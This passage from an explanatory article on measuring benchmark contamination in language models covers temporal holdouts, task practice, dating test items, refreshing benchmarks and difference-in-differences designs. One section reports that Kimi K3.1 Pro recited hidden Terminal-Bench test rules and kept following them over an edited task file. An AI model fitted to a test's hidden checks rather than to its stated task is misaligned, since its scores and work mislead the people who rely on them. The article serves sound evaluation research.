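They then fine-tuned every model on the same task data and measured the lead again. For MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, they used about 100,000 examples from other multiple-choice benchmarks. For GSM8K, the set of school arithmetic problems, they used about 600,000 mathematics examples.

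| Comparison | Lead on MMLU | Lead on GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Newer over older models, as released | 7.3 points | 19.1 points |
| Newer over older models, after the same fine-tuning | 0.5 points | 0.5 points |
| Older models with task practice over the same models without it | 8.6 points | 22.3 points |
| The same two groups, after further fine-tuning of both | 0.6 points | 0.6 points |

The newer models' lead almost disappeared, mostly because the older models improved. The last two rows show a control experiment in which Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues gave some older models practice on the task. Those models then led the other older models by about as much as the newer models had, and fine-tuning both groups removed the lead. Accuracy still rose steadily with pretraining computation after fine-tuning, so a ceiling on scores can't explain the result.

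Another experiment makes memorization an unlikely explanation for the lead. On ARC (school science questions) and HellaSwag (common-sense reasoning), newer models had no significant lead in the usual format, which scores the answer that the model gives the highest probability as a continuation. When the researchers listed the options and asked the model to pick one, as in MMLU, a large lead appeared. The questions were the same in both formats, so the newer models were apparently better at answering multiple-choice questions.

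The adjustment is possible only if the tester can fine-tune every model in the comparison. It measures how well the models perform after equal practice, which may differ from how well they perform as released.

### Why newer items miss the effect of practice

As the MuSR experiment suggested, practice also raises scores on newer items of the same type, so a comparison by date doesn't reveal its effect. Practice can also make memorization harder to detect. In the first section's example, a model that had memorized half the older items and could solve 60% of any set without recall had a drop of 20 points. Suppose task practice raises the share it can solve to 80%. It then scores 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 90% on the older items and 80% on the newer ones. The drop halves to 10 points, although the model has memorized the same items.

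Testing a model on new types of task can reveal contamination that testing it on new items of an old type cannot. Li and Flanigan compared whole datasets rather than items within one benchmark. They use "task contamination" to mean that a model's training data includes training examples for a task, which spoils any test of how the model handles a task it has seen few or no examples of.

Li and Flanigan tested 12 models, from the first GPT-3 to Vicuna, on 16 classification datasets and checked whether each model beat the majority baseline, the score from always choosing the most common answer. Of the 192 model-dataset pairs, 136 involved a dataset released before the model's training data were collected and 56 involved a later one. Models beat the baseline significantly more often on the earlier datasets. Harder new datasets could produce the same pattern, so they removed tasks known to be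 difficult for language models. They also checked that the accuracy of an ordinary fine-tuned model was unrelated to a dataset's release year. Their comparison still can't distinguish the effect of training on examples of a task from that of seeing its test items.

A search of the fine-tuning data for two open models, Alpaca and Vicuna, gave more direct evidence. Outside groups made both models in 2023 by fine-tuning Meta's LLaMA on text from OpenAI models. Vicuna's data contained 33 examples of RTE, a task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, and Vicuna's accuracy on RTE was 10.6 points higher than LLaMA's. Alpaca's data contained eight examples of SST-2, which asks whether a film review is positive, and its accuracy on that task was 14.6 points higher than LLaMA's.

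Across both models, accuracy rose in all five cases where the search found more than one example of a task, and in only four of the 18 cases where it found none. This suggests that even a few dozen examples can help. But fine-tuning clearly changes scores for other reasons too, since the largest gain, Alpaca's 24.2 points on CREPE, came on a task for which the search found no examples.

### Whether gains from practice count as capability

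Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues start from the view that training on the test task is acceptable, or at least unavoidable, because a model trained only to predict text has to learn somehow to answer questions. Someone who needs arithmetic problems solved benefits from a model that has practiced them, whatever the reason for its higher score.

The opposing view is that a benchmark is usually meant to measure something broader than performance in its own format. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) uses "benchmaxxing" to mean optimizing for a benchmark without training on its test items. Benchmaxxing typically produces a high score that does not carry over to altered tasks, such as MaxxBench's modified coding tasks.

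Both views are compatible with the definition of capability used here, the ability to solve unseen items of a given kind. The 19-point lead on GSM8K is a real gain on school arithmetic problems. But it's poor evidence that newer models learn more from the same amount of pretraining, since the older models matched them after ordinary fine-tuning. The MMLU lead is less useful in practice because few people need a model to choose among four listed answers. If the ARC questions are representative, much of that lead is weak evidence of subject knowledge.

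### Kimi K3.1 Pro and the hidden rules of Terminal-Bench

In late 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, showed unusually specific signs that its post-training had included test content. Terminal-Bench gives coding agents (models that act through software tools) realistic tasks in a computer terminal. It checks their work with tests in a separate container, so the agents cannot read the tests while they work.

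On November 3, 2026, Joachim Schaeffer and Tilman Räuker of R40 Research reported that Kimi K3.1 Pro often stated rules from these hidden tests as though they were part of its instructions. According to *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, it did this in 23.3% of its attempts, while its predecessor, Kimi K3, did it in none. When Schaeffer and Räuker edited a task file to contradict such a rule, K3.1 Pro kept applying the old rule.

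*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* also describes an independent replication on Terminal-Bench 4.0, with one attempt per task. A second model judged whether the agent had stated a hidden rule that appeared in neither its instructions nor its tool outputs. This requirement excludes rules the agent had just found online.

| Setting | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| While solving the task | 9 of 63 tasks | 1 of 63 tasks |
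| When asked to list its instructions, with the start of its reasoning already written | 34 of 66 tasks | 6 of 66 tasks |

If the two models were equally likely to state hidden rules, a difference as large as 9 to 1 would occur less than 2% of the time. In one task, the agent had to harmonize a melody in the style of a Bach chorale. The instructions included nothing about vocal ranges, but K3.1 Pro listed all four ranges that the hidden tests check. A model that knows music theory might guess conventional ranges, which weakens this example. The second setting also encourages the model to invent instructions, because it asks for a list of them. The edited task is better evidence, because a model that was only guessing sensible rules should follow a file that contradicts them.

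The comparison with Kimi K3 suggests that K3.1 Pro learned the rules in post-training. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) describes K3.1 Pro as a post-trained version of K3, which came out in July. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) adds that it received substantially more reinforcement learning, across hundreds of task domains. The results don't show how the model learned the rules. The test files may have been in the fine-tuning data, or the model may have learned from repeated attempts graded by the tests.

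Terminal-Bench describes version 4.0 as an update that adjusts time and computing limits, fixes tasks and removes those that had become too easy. The version's release date is therefore weak evidence of when its tasks first became public, and a tester looking for newer items could easily mistake old tasks for new ones.

### Precautions

The tester should fix the exact version of the model and record the date of the test, because an undated name may later refer to different weights. Fixing the version means keeping the files if the weights are open, or choosing a dated version of a served model where the developer offers one. *OWE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of engineering tasks, specifies the "1017" checkpoint of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash but gives only the undated identifier "gemini-4-carbon" for Google's model.

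Items published after a fixed version of a model is released avoid every training route in the table. If the developer can change the model without notice, the items need to be newer than the last possible update, so the best time to test is soon after they appear. The tester should also make sure the developer won't train on the submitted items. Otherwise, the items may not be new to the next version.

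Search should be off unless the test is meant to measure it. *OWE-Bench* lets its agents search a frozen copy of the web from October 1, 2026, but gives them no other network access. A frozen copy works for a temporal holdout only if it is older than the test items. Terminal-Bench leaves the internet open and tells agents not to look for solutions, which its developers describe as "surprisingly effective". An instruction is still a weaker safeguard than blocking internet access, particularly when the agent might come across an answer by accident.

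If the developer publishes both a base model and its post-trained version, the tester can run the same items on both. Suppose post-training raises the score from 50% to 75% on older items and from 45% to 60% on newer ones. If the two sets are similar in difficulty and format, the extra 10 points gained on the older items suggest that post-training included some of those items or close copies of them. Both models need the same prompts, with a few worked examples so that the base model doesn't fail merely because it can't follow the format.

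Equal gains are harder to interpret, because post-training may have taught a general skill or included both sets of items. The base model may also have seen test items, as *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* found for several open models, or practiced the task during pretraining. In either case, comparing against its score understates how much training on the benchmark has added, so the tester still needs items from after the release.

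## Collecting and dating the test items

Once testers have chosen a cutoff, they need items that first became public after it. Contests, software projects, research papers, news outlets and forecasting sites regularly provide dated material. These sources differ in how hard the answers are to grade and how much of the material is really new.

### Sources and their costs

| Source | Date to use | Grading | Main weakness |
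|---|---|---|---|
| Programming contests | Day of the contest | Automatic, by running tests | Weak tests let wrong programs pass |
| Mathematics contests with short answers | Day of the contest | Automatic | Few problems, and top models solve most of them |
| Mathematics contests with proofs | Day of the contest | Expert graders | Only 6 to 12 problems each |
| Bug reports in software projects | First public report or fix | Automatic, with the project's own tests | The tester has to rebuild each project as it was |
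| Research papers | First public version of the result | Automatic if there is one short answer | Someone has to check each question against the paper |
| News | First report of the event | Automatic for short answers | Many stories repeat older facts |
| Forecasting questions | Day the answer becomes known | Automatic, after a wait | Lucky guesses count as correct |

The programming site LeetCode adds about 350 problems a year, Xia, Shen and colleagues (2025) report in *LeetCodeDataset*. To grade answers, they had a language model write test inputs, more than 100 per problem on average, and ran a verified solution to get the correct outputs. They warn that some wrong programs may still pass. They estimated release dates from the site's weekly contests and the problems' ID numbers, so a tester should leave out problems dated close to the model's training cutoff. LiveCodeBench, a widely used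 benchmark, draws on LeetCode and two similar sites.

Mathematics contests supply few test items. The AIME has 30 problems a year, and a program can check the answers. The International Mathematical Olympiad has six and requires proofs, so Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) had two expert judges grade every solution for *MathArena*. Contests are also becoming too easy for models. In *Beyond Benchmarks*, Dekoninck, Jovanović and colleagues (2026) explain that the same research group had retired all its contest benchmarks by late 2026 because of high scores and possible contamination.

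The group now takes questions from new mathematics papers. Each month a language model screens abstracts and rejects about 95% of them. It then writes questions from the remaining papers and checks them against the text, and a person reviews the results. One edition takes about $100 in model calls and a day of human work. Running the tested models costs extra, and the group skipped the July 2026 edition because it lacked money.

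SWE-rebench collects bug reports from open-source software projects. These reports often come with tests that the developers wrote for their own fix, and those tests can reject a correct fix that works differently.

### The first public trace

The relevant date for a test item is the earliest day a developer could have collected the problem or its answer from a public source. For a contest problem, this is normally the day of the contest, since solutions tend to appear online soon afterwards.

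Open problems and forecasting questions can be public for years before their answers are known, so the date that matters is the answer's. For 25 of the 57 questions that Dekoninck and colleagues took from papers in August 2026, an earlier paper had described the answer as unknown, which is good evidence that the answer was new.

For forecasting questions, even the answer's date can mislead, because the training data may include earlier figures close to the answer. *Evaluating LLMs at Evaluating Temporal Generalization* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a question about President Biden's approval rating on June 7, 2024. A model trained on polls up to the end of May could come very close with little forecasting skill. A gap of several months between the training cutoff and the event reduces this advantage.

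A benchmark can be much newer than its items, as with Terminal-Bench. White, Dooley and colleagues (2024) introduced LiveBench in June 2024. It included problems from the 2024 AIME and two 2023 contests, with changes to the wording and the order of the answers. Training data that ended in April 2024 could have included all the original problems.

### Older versions of the 2025 AIME problems

A problem can also be older than the contest it appears in. Researchers often treat the date of the 2025 AIME, held on February 6 and 12, as protection against contamination. *SOD* (2026), a paper on training small agents, says the problems are unlikely to be in the pretraining data of models with earlier cutoffs. *USA* (2026), on a similar subject, makes the weaker claim that the date can help reduce the risk.

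Balunovic and colleagues used OpenAI's search agent, Deep Research, to look for earlier versions of the contest problems. They found 8 of the 30 AIME problems in similar form on Quora, Wyzant and Mathematics Stack Exchange, and one problem from another 2025 contest, HMMT, on a puzzle forum.

The first AIME problem asks for the sum of all bases *b* above 9 in which 17 divides 97. In base *b*, these numbers are *b* + 7 and 9*b* + 7. The Quora question asks in which bases *b* + 7 divides 9*b* + 7, which is the same problem without the base notation. Since 9*b* + 7 = 9(*b* + 7) − 56, *b* + 7 must divide 56. This leaves bases 21 and 49, whose sum is 70. A model that remembered those two bases would only have to recognize the problem and add the bases.

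Balunovic and colleagues say that the eight problems are mostly easier ones and do not affect the overall results. This is reasonable for strong models such as GPT-5, which scored 95% and would probably have solved them anyway. But the eight problems make up 27% of the exam, and GPT-4o scored only 12% and Llama 4 Maverick 22.5%, so recall of older versions could in principle account for all their correct answers.

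The organizers' own vetting had not prevented this, so a tester needs separate checks:

- Search for the item's exact wording on pages from before the cutoff, then for the same question in plain terms or other notation. An exact search for the AIME problem would miss the Quora page.
- Look through past contests and problem collections, including those in other languages.
- Rank older items by similarity of meaning, using a model that turns texts into lists of numbers, and have a person compare the closest matches.
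- For an item from a paper, check whether earlier work already implies the answer. Dekoninck and colleagues make this part of their automated review.

These searches can find an older version but can't prove that none exists. The tester should keep the items with known older versions in a separate group and report the score with and without them.

### New claims about old facts

Even an item with no older version may ask about something the model already knows. *Novel Claim or Déjà Vu?* (He, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) measures how often this happens in fact-checking, where a system decides whether a public claim is true. It compares 491 claims from AVeriTeC, a benchmark whose latest claim dates from October 2020, with ClaimReview2025Q4, a new set of 901 claims published between October and December 2025.

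Six models each wrote a fact-checking article about every claim from memory. Another model then extracted the pieces of evidence from this article and from the one by professional fact-checkers. He and colleagues matched the two sets of evidence one to one so as to make the total similarity as high as possible:

score = (total similarity of the matched pairs) / (number of pieces of evidence in the professional article).

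A claim was flagged as partly known if it passed the threshold on all three measures of similarity, one based on shared words and two on meaning. Across the six models, the share of new claims flagged ranged from 17.1% for GPT-5.2 to 29.3% for Qwen3.5-122B-A10B. Qwen's cutoff is unknown, so its training data may include text from late 2025. But the share was 23.0% for GPT-4o mini, whose stated cutoff is October 2023, two years before the claims were published.

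A model can sometimes judge a recent claim using older information. One claim from December 25, 2025 was that an English town had canceled a fireworks show so that a walrus could sleep. Scarborough had done so in 2022, and the BBC had reported it. Another claim, that Barron Trump had announced a run for the US Senate in 2028, was new, but a model could doubt it because Trump was born in 2006 and senators must be at least 30.

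He and colleagues call such claims contaminated, although the claims themselves need not have been in the training data. Whether old knowledge spoils a test depends on what the test is for. Combining a birth year with an age limit is a real skill, but a test of whether a system can find evidence about new events should leave out claims the system can settle from memory.

All six models were more accurate on the claims they partly knew, by 5.0 to 10.9 percentage points, even though they could search the web. The difference was statistically significant for four models. Both groups of claims came from the same three months, so changes over time can't explain the difference. The partly known claims may have been easier, though, because more information is available about well-documented events.

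The filter is imprecise and discards most of the claims. The two measures based on meaning agreed with human judgments on 76% and 82% of a sample of 180 claims. When He and colleagues kept only the claims that no measure had flagged for any model, 154 of the 901 were left.

### New protein structures that resemble old ones

Structural biologists can more directly measure how closely a new item resembles the training data. Škrinjar, Eberhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating generalization in protein–ligand cofolding methods*, tested four models that predict how a small molecule, such as a drug, binds to a protein. Their benchmark, Runs N' Poses, has 2,600 structures released after September 30, 2021, the training cutoff of all four models.

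For each structure, they looked for the most similar one in the training data. They measured similarity by multiplying the overlap between the two binding sites by the overlap in the position and chemistry of the two molecules. The models' accuracy rose with similarity. On 90 of the least similar molecules, AlphaFold3's top-ranked prediction succeeded only 29% of the time, according to *Co-folding with a Soup of Representations* (2026).

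The unfamiliar structures were not inherently harder. A conventional physics-based program given the protein's correct shape did about equally well at every level of similarity to the training data. For the most familiar structures, copying the molecule's position from the closest training example came close to AlphaFold3's accuracy when only position was scored.

About 75% of the molecules had a similarity above 50 on a scale of 0 to 100, so the average mostly reflects familiar cases. A model that succeeded on 80% of these and 30% of the rest would score 67.5% overall, even though every structure was released after the cutoff. Newer items are therefore worth grouping by their similarity to older ones, with a score reported for each group.

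Similarity to the training data may matter less for some proteins. *Large-scale prospective evaluation of co-folding across hundreds of Mac1–ligand complexes* reports that, for the protein Mac1, co-folding models can accurately place molecules unlike those in their training data. AlphaFold3 put 92% of 489 molecules in the right area of the binding site, though this is a looser criterion than the one used for Runs N' Poses.

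### How three benchmarks stay up to date

| | LiveBench | AntiLeakBench | FreshBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Items | Contest problems, puzzles, and tasks based on recent articles and data | Questions about facts that have changed | Forecasting questions and recent text |
| Replacement | About one sixth per monthly update | Complete rebuild when needed | Continuous collection |
| Kept private | The newest items, for one month | Nothing | No hidden set |
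| Comparison over time | Reruns of 40–50 models on new items | The same question templates for every period | The same measures for every period |

LiveBench replaces one sixth of its questions each month, starting with the oldest and easiest tasks, so a full replacement takes about half a year. *Position* (2026), a paper on evidence for claims of record performance, still describes this schedule. Even if LiveBench always removed the oldest questions first, only half of the current set would be newer than the training data of a model whose cutoff was three months ago. A tester therefore needs the date of each question as well as the latest version of the benchmark.

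Removing easy tasks also makes the benchmark harder, which can lower a model's score. White and colleagues limit the leaderboard to 40–50 models so they can run them all on about 200 questions a month. This lets readers compare models within one version of the benchmark, but not a score from 2024 with one from 2026.

*AntiLeakBench* (Wu, Pan and colleagues, 2024) deals with old content by asking only about facts that changed after a model's cutoff. A program searches Wikidata, a public database that records when many facts began and ended, for changes such as Lionel Messi's move from Paris Saint-Germain to Inter Miami. It excludes cases where a fact returns to its old value, then writes a question from a template and adds a Wikipedia article from after the change. Human checkers found about 97% of the answers correct. The multiple-choice version of a simple question includes the outdated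 answer, so a tester can see when a model relies on old knowledge instead of the article.

The benchmark needs no manual work to update, but Wu and colleagues go too far in calling it "strictly contamination-free". Wikidata gives the date when a player joins a team or an official takes office, but the news often comes out earlier and may already be in a model's training data. Messi, for example, announced his move in June 2023 and joined in July. The method also works only for facts that a database can track. Wu and colleagues avoided programming tasks because it is hard to identify exactly what knowledge they require.

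FreshBench, by Zhu and colleagues, combines questions from the forecasting site Good Judgment Open with recent text from news sites, Wikipedia and research papers. It scores models on the text with a measure like perplexity, but averaged over characters instead of tokens so that models with different tokenizers can be compared. It then compares a model's results on text from 3, 6, 9 and 12 months after the model's release with its results on text from the six months before.

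For forecasting questions, the number of options varies, so FreshBench adjusts each month's accuracy for guessing:

score = Φ(√*n* × (*P* − *G*) / √(*P*(1 − *P*))).

Here *n* is the number of questions, *P* is the model's accuracy, *G* is the accuracy expected from guessing, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns the result into a number between 0 and 1. Because the score also depends on *n*, a model that gets 50% right where guessing would get 30% scores 0.90 in a month with 10 questions and 0.99 in a month with 40. The difference *P* − *G* is a better basis for comparing months.

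### Publishing the items or hiding them

When items are public, others can find mistakes in them and look for older versions. Balunovic and colleagues object to private benchmarks because outsiders can't verify the results and the owners may give some companies access. Private benchmarks can also be expensive because they need newly written questions. Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of difficult expert questions, required a prize pool of $500,000.

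Once test items are published, later models may train on them. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* reports a test in which four public base models received a few examples from each of 20 benchmarks and continued the text. Some wrote out other test items in full, including the options and answers. The paper proposes recalculating scores with every leaked item marked wrong. This correction is harsh because a model might have solved some of those items without having seen them. Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 items right, including all 30 that leaked. Marking those 30 wrong lowers its score to 50%, while leaving them out gives 50 out of 70, or 71%.

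Hiding the items does not prevent a model from being trained on similar ones. Dekoninck and colleagues used their own question-writing method to produce almost 6,000 training questions from older papers. Fine-tuning a small model on answers to these raised its score by 2.8 points on newer questions of the main type, and by 10.6 points on a true-or-false test about mathematical claims. Anyone who knows a benchmark's question-writing method can do the same.

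The best option for many testers is to hide the items only until they have run every model. LiveBench does something similar by delaying publication for one month. Dekoninck and colleagues instead publish their questions and retire them after three months. They also block internet access during the test because the source papers contain the answers. A tester who delays publication can first post a cryptographic hash of the items, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. Others can then confirm that the tester didn't swap items after seeing the results. After publication, the items can serve as older items in tests of later models.

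## Comparing scores before and after the cutoff

Once the items have dates, a tester can compare a model's scores in several ways. The simplest is a single subtraction, but it relies on a strong assumption about the items. Other designs also use how often each item appears online, or a second model's scores, and can rely on weaker assumptions.

### The plain drop

The post-cutoff drop (older accuracy minus newer accuracy) measures the effect of recall only if the model would otherwise have scored the same on both sets. Programming contests come fairly close to this condition because their problems have difficulty ratings. Huang, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Competition-Level Problems are Effective LLM Evaluators*, gave GPT-4 almost 5,000 Codeforces problems and submitted its programs to the site's own judge. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *ELABORATION*, made the same before-and-after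 comparison for later models on 8,320 problems from Codeforces and AtCoder, another contest site. The two groups set different boundaries between difficulty levels.

| Model | Difficulty | Older items | Newer items | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Easy | 81.4% | 11.7% | 69.7 points |
| GPT-4 | Medium | 43.7% | 0.0% | 43.7 points |
| GPT-4 | Hard | 11.4% | 0.0% | 11.4 points |
| GPT-4o | Easy | 80.4% | 74.1% | 6.3 points |
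| GPT-4o | Medium | 50.5% | 31.7% | 18.8 points |
| GPT-4o | Hard | 20.8% | 10.3% | 10.5 points |

GPT-4's drop on easy problems is too large for an ordinary change in difficulty to explain. Codeforces bases its difficulty ratings on contestants' results, so people found the older and newer easy problems about equally hard. If memorization explains the whole drop, the formula in the first section implies that GPT-4 had memorized 79% of the older easy problems.

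GPT-4o's smaller drops are harder to interpret. Its overall score fell from 50.6% to 38.7%. That score gives the three difficulty levels equal weight, so a larger share of hard problems can't explain the drop, but the newer problems could still be harder within each level. Another result from Yang and colleagues supports this possibility. When a second model with access to correct solutions acted as a teacher, GPT-4o's scores rose to 64.0% on older problems and 48.8% on newer ones. The gap between older and newer problems grew from 11.9 to 15.2 points, even though recall should matter less to a model getting expert help.

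Scores can also drop after the cutoff without any memorization if newer items require newer knowledge. *LiveMedBench* (2026), a benchmark of medical cases, reports that 32 of 38 models did worse on cases from after their cutoffs, and attributes the declines to both contamination and outdated medical knowledge. A model that follows last year's treatment guidelines will get some new cases wrong even if none of the older cases were in its training data.

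The medical comparison also understates the drop in scores, because it compares the newer cases with the full dataset, which includes them. If a share *w* of the cases is older than the cutoff, the reported drop is *w* times the actual drop from older to newer cases. The largest reported drop was 3.99 points, for Kimi K2. If half the cases were older than that model's cutoff, its actual drop would be about 8 points.

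*ORQA* (2026), a benchmark of professional knowledge, reports that 14 of 15 models did at least as well on newer items as on older ones, and takes this as a sign that contamination is unlikely. But the result would be the same if the newer items were easier, and GPT-5.4 had only three newer items.

### Month-by-month curves

A tester with enough items can calculate accuracy for each month and look for a sudden fall at the cutoff:

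accuracy in month *t* = items solved from month *t* / all items from month *t*.

This requires a weaker assumption than the plain drop in scores does. Difficulty may change over the years, as long as it doesn't jump at the cutoff.

*LiveCodeBench* (Jain, Han and colleagues, 2024) drew such curves for 511 problems from May 2023 to May 2024. DeepSeek's 33-billion-parameter coding model, released in September 2023, did much worse on LeetCode problems that appeared after August 2023. The base model, without DeepSeek's fine-tuning, fell from about 60% on the May problems to about 0% on the September ones, which suggests that the older problems were in the pretraining data. GPT-4o's scores fell on LeetCode problems from November 2023 on, just after its stated cutoff.

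The curves for AtCoder stayed fairly flat. If DeepSeek's model were worse at recent contest problems in general, its AtCoder scores should have fallen too. More likely, its training data contained more LeetCode material, although LeetCode's problems could also have changed that autumn.

The problems probably didn't become much harder in September, because GPT-4 Turbo's scores show no comparable fall. The tested version had a cutoff of April 2023, so every problem in the set was new to it. However, the set has only 235 LeetCode problems, or about 18 a month, so a single month's score is very uncertain. Rewording the problems can also remove the drop, as the next section explains.

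The right boundary may also depend on the source of the items. For the same DeepSeek model, Huang and colleagues divided Codeforces problems at March 2023. The model's accuracy was 32.7% on easy problems from before that date and 9.0% on easy problems from after it. If the model's training data included LeetCode problems up to August, it may also have included some of the Codeforces problems they counted as newer.

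Smoothing makes the boundary harder to locate. To draw their curves, Huang and colleagues averaged each problem's score with those of the 25 problems before and 25 after it. Even a sudden drop at the cutoff then looks like a slope that begins 25 problems before it and ends 25 after. Monthly scores avoid this, but each is based on fewer problems.

### Whether widely copied problems lose their advantage

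If memorization explains the higher scores on older items, it should help most with problems that appear often in the training data. Researchers usually can't count those appearances, but they can count copies on the public web.

In 2023, Roberts and colleagues compared how GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo scored on Codeforces problems from before and after the models' September 2021 cutoff. Their data covered 6,738 older problems and 1,378 newer ones. For each problem, they ran the model's program on the available test cases and recorded how many it passed. They also collected every public GitHub repository that mentioned Codeforces and counted how often each problem's title or ID appeared.

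They then fitted a regression to the odds of passing a test case. A pass rate of 80% means odds of 4 to 1, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of that number:

log-odds of passing = *a* + *b* × difficulty + *c* × log(GitHub mentions).

The values of *a*, *b* and *c* may differ before and after the cutoff. The odds ratio for GitHub mentions is *e*^*c*, the factor by which the odds of passing are multiplied when the logarithm of the number of mentions rises by one. A ratio of 1 means no association.

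| Model | Odds ratio for GitHub mentions, older problems | Odds ratio for GitHub mentions, newer problems |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 1.045 (95% interval 1.039 to 1.051) | 1.000 (0.986 to 1.014) |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 1.025 (1.019 to 1.031) | 1.014 (0.998 to 1.030) |

At equal difficulty, GPT-4 did better on older problems that had more mentions on GitHub. Among newer problems, mentions made no difference.

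GPT-4 did better on widely copied problems only before the cutoff, which is stronger evidence of memorization than a drop in scores alone because fewer other explanations fit it. If the newer problems were harder, GPT-4's scores would fall, but that wouldn't by itself remove the advantage of widely copied problems. Those problems might also be easier for a reason the ratings don't reflect, such as using standard methods, but then GPT-4 should have done better on the widely copied newer problems too.

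The result for GPT-3.5 Turbo is much less clear. Roberts and colleagues describe the change as significant for both models, but based on the published intervals, the change for GPT-3.5 Turbo is only about 1.3 times its standard error, compared with almost six times for GPT-4. The true uncertainty is probably larger than the intervals suggest, because the regression counts test cases as separate trials even though one mistake in a program can make it fail many of them. Some problems have more than 500 test cases.

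The association is also small. If the researchers used natural logarithms, a problem with 100 times as many mentions as another has about 22% higher odds of passing, which would raise a 50% pass rate to 55%. Memorization may have added more than five points, because GitHub mentions are a rough measure of what was in the training data. The researchers counted them in July 2023, almost two years after the cutoff. The counts also didn't predict whether a model could give a problem's title from its ID, although they should have if more mentions lead to better recall.

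Both models still did better on easier problems after the cutoff, so their success didn't depend entirely on memorized solutions. Roberts and colleagues acknowledge that some unmeasured factor could affect both a problem's exposure and the models' results, and that the training data included a little material from after the cutoff.

On Project Euler, the models had to give the final answer without running any code. Across 765 older puzzles, the odds ratio relating mentions of a puzzle to GPT-4 solving it was 1.478. Neither model solved any of the roughly 70 newer puzzles. The drop is striking, but it can't show that the association disappeared, because mentions can't predict which puzzles a model will solve if it solves none.

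### Two models with different cutoffs

GPT-4 Turbo's flat curve helped to interpret DeepSeek's fall because both models were tested on the same problems. Difference-in-differences, a method from econometrics, quantifies this kind of comparison. It requires one set of items that only one of the models could have seen and another that neither could have seen.

Suppose model A has a cutoff of January 2025 and model B has a cutoff of January 2026.

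| | Items from 2025 | Items from 2026 | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 40% | 35% | 5 points |
| Model B | 70% | 55% | 15 points |
| B's gain over A | 30 points | 20 points | |

Model B gains 30 points on items it may have seen and 20 on items that neither model saw. The difference is

(70 − 40) − (55 − 35) = 10 points.

A third of B's gain on the 2025 items therefore doesn't carry over to new ones. Subtracting A's drop from B's gives the same answer, 15 − 5 = 10 points. Model A saw neither set, so its 5-point drop can't come from recall and is an estimate of how much harder the 2026 items are. If we had compared only B's two scores, we would have attributed its whole 15-point drop to recall.

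The key assumption is that changes in difficulty affect both models alike. This is doubtful when one model is much stronger, because a percentage point doesn't mean the same thing everywhere on the scale. A fall from 95% to 90% doubles the number of errors, while a fall from 50% to 45% raises it by only a tenth. Log-odds allow for this by stretching the ends of the scale:

| | Items from 2025 | Items from 2026 |
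|---|---|---|
| Model A | −0.41 | −0.62 |
| Model B | 0.85 | 0.20 |
| B's gain over A | 1.25 | 0.82 |

The difference is about 0.43, so B's advantage in odds is about 1.5 times as large on the items it may have seen. Both calculations give the same sign here, but they don't always. If A falls from 50% to 40% and B from 95% to 90%, B's drop is 5 points smaller than A's but 0.34 larger in log-odds. A result whose sign depends on the scale is weak evidence, and the usual remedy is to choose models with more similar scores.

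Even on a suitable scale, the items may affect the two models differently. If they require recent knowledge, model A is at a growing disadvantage because its training data ended a year earlier. This would lower A's score on the 2026 items, make B's gain there look larger and hide some of the recall. A mistake about the cutoff can also make the difference too small, because if A's training data included some of the 2025 items, recall raises A's score as well.

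Task practice raises B's score on both sets, so it counts as a gain that carries over to the newer material. *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles* (2024), which uses difference-in-differences to study memorization during training, finds that larger models memorize more strongly and for longer, so the result applies only to B.

### A real comparison, with forecasting questions

In *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared two models on forecasting questions whose answers became known in the last quarter of 2024. They took September 2024 as the cutoff for GPT-5.1 and January 2025 for DeepSeek-V3.2. They told the models to use only knowledge from before 2023, so the study also tested whether models can ignore what they know.

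The researchers measured accuracy with the Brier score, (*p* − *y*)², where *p* is the forecast probability and *y* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and a forecast of 50% always scores 0.25.

| | Last quarter of 2024 | After both cutoffs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0.204 | 0.21 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.136 | 0.23 |

DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 0.068 better on the questions from late 2024 but about 0.02 worse on questions that were new to both models. The difference-in-differences is about 0.09, a large effect on this scale. Harder questions can't easily explain it, because both models answered the same questions.

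The comparison's weak point is DeepSeek's cutoff, which the company doesn't publish and FinDendro put in the third quarter of 2024. The forecasting results suggest that this is another case of training data extending past a measured cutoff. The comparison also lacks a reported margin of error, so it is hard to say how precise the 0.09 is.

Human forecasters provide a second comparison. Li, Wang and colleagues examined predictions that people made on the forecasting site Metaculus in the first two weeks of each question, before the outcomes were known. People scored 0.232 on questions from before all the models' cutoffs and 0.243 on questions from after them, where lower is better. This small change suggests that the later questions were probably not much harder. The models averaged 0.11 on the earlier questions and 0.24 on the later ones, and subtracting the human change leaves about 0.12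 of that 0.13 decline in performance.

### Finding models that can be compared

Suitable pairs of models are scarce. In *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, Xiao and Cheng (2026) tried to compare models that could have seen a benchmark with models that couldn't. In a dataset of 12 models and 11 benchmarks, nine benchmarks had no model old enough for a clean comparison.

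A larger dataset of 69 models did not solve the problem, because the few clean models were old and weak. For GSM8K, the estimated effect of exposure in log-odds was +1.724 with all items weighted equally and −0.777 with more weight on the more precise estimates. The estimate became stable only when Xiao and Cheng chose a benchmark from the middle of the models' date range, so that exposed and clean models overlapped in ability. The estimated effect was then +0.248, about seven times its standard error.

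The effect of the cutoff is also hard to isolate when comparing models from different companies. *Same Text, Different Numbers* (2026), a study of how models rate the same texts, notes that a model's cutoff is "almost perfectly collinear with the model itself". With one model per company, models with different cutoffs also differ in training methods, size and much else. Two versions from the same developer are usually a better choice if their scores on unseen items are reasonably close.

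With several models, a tester can combine all the comparisons in one equation:

log-odds that model *m* solves item *i* = ability of *m* − difficulty of *i* + *δ* × exposure.

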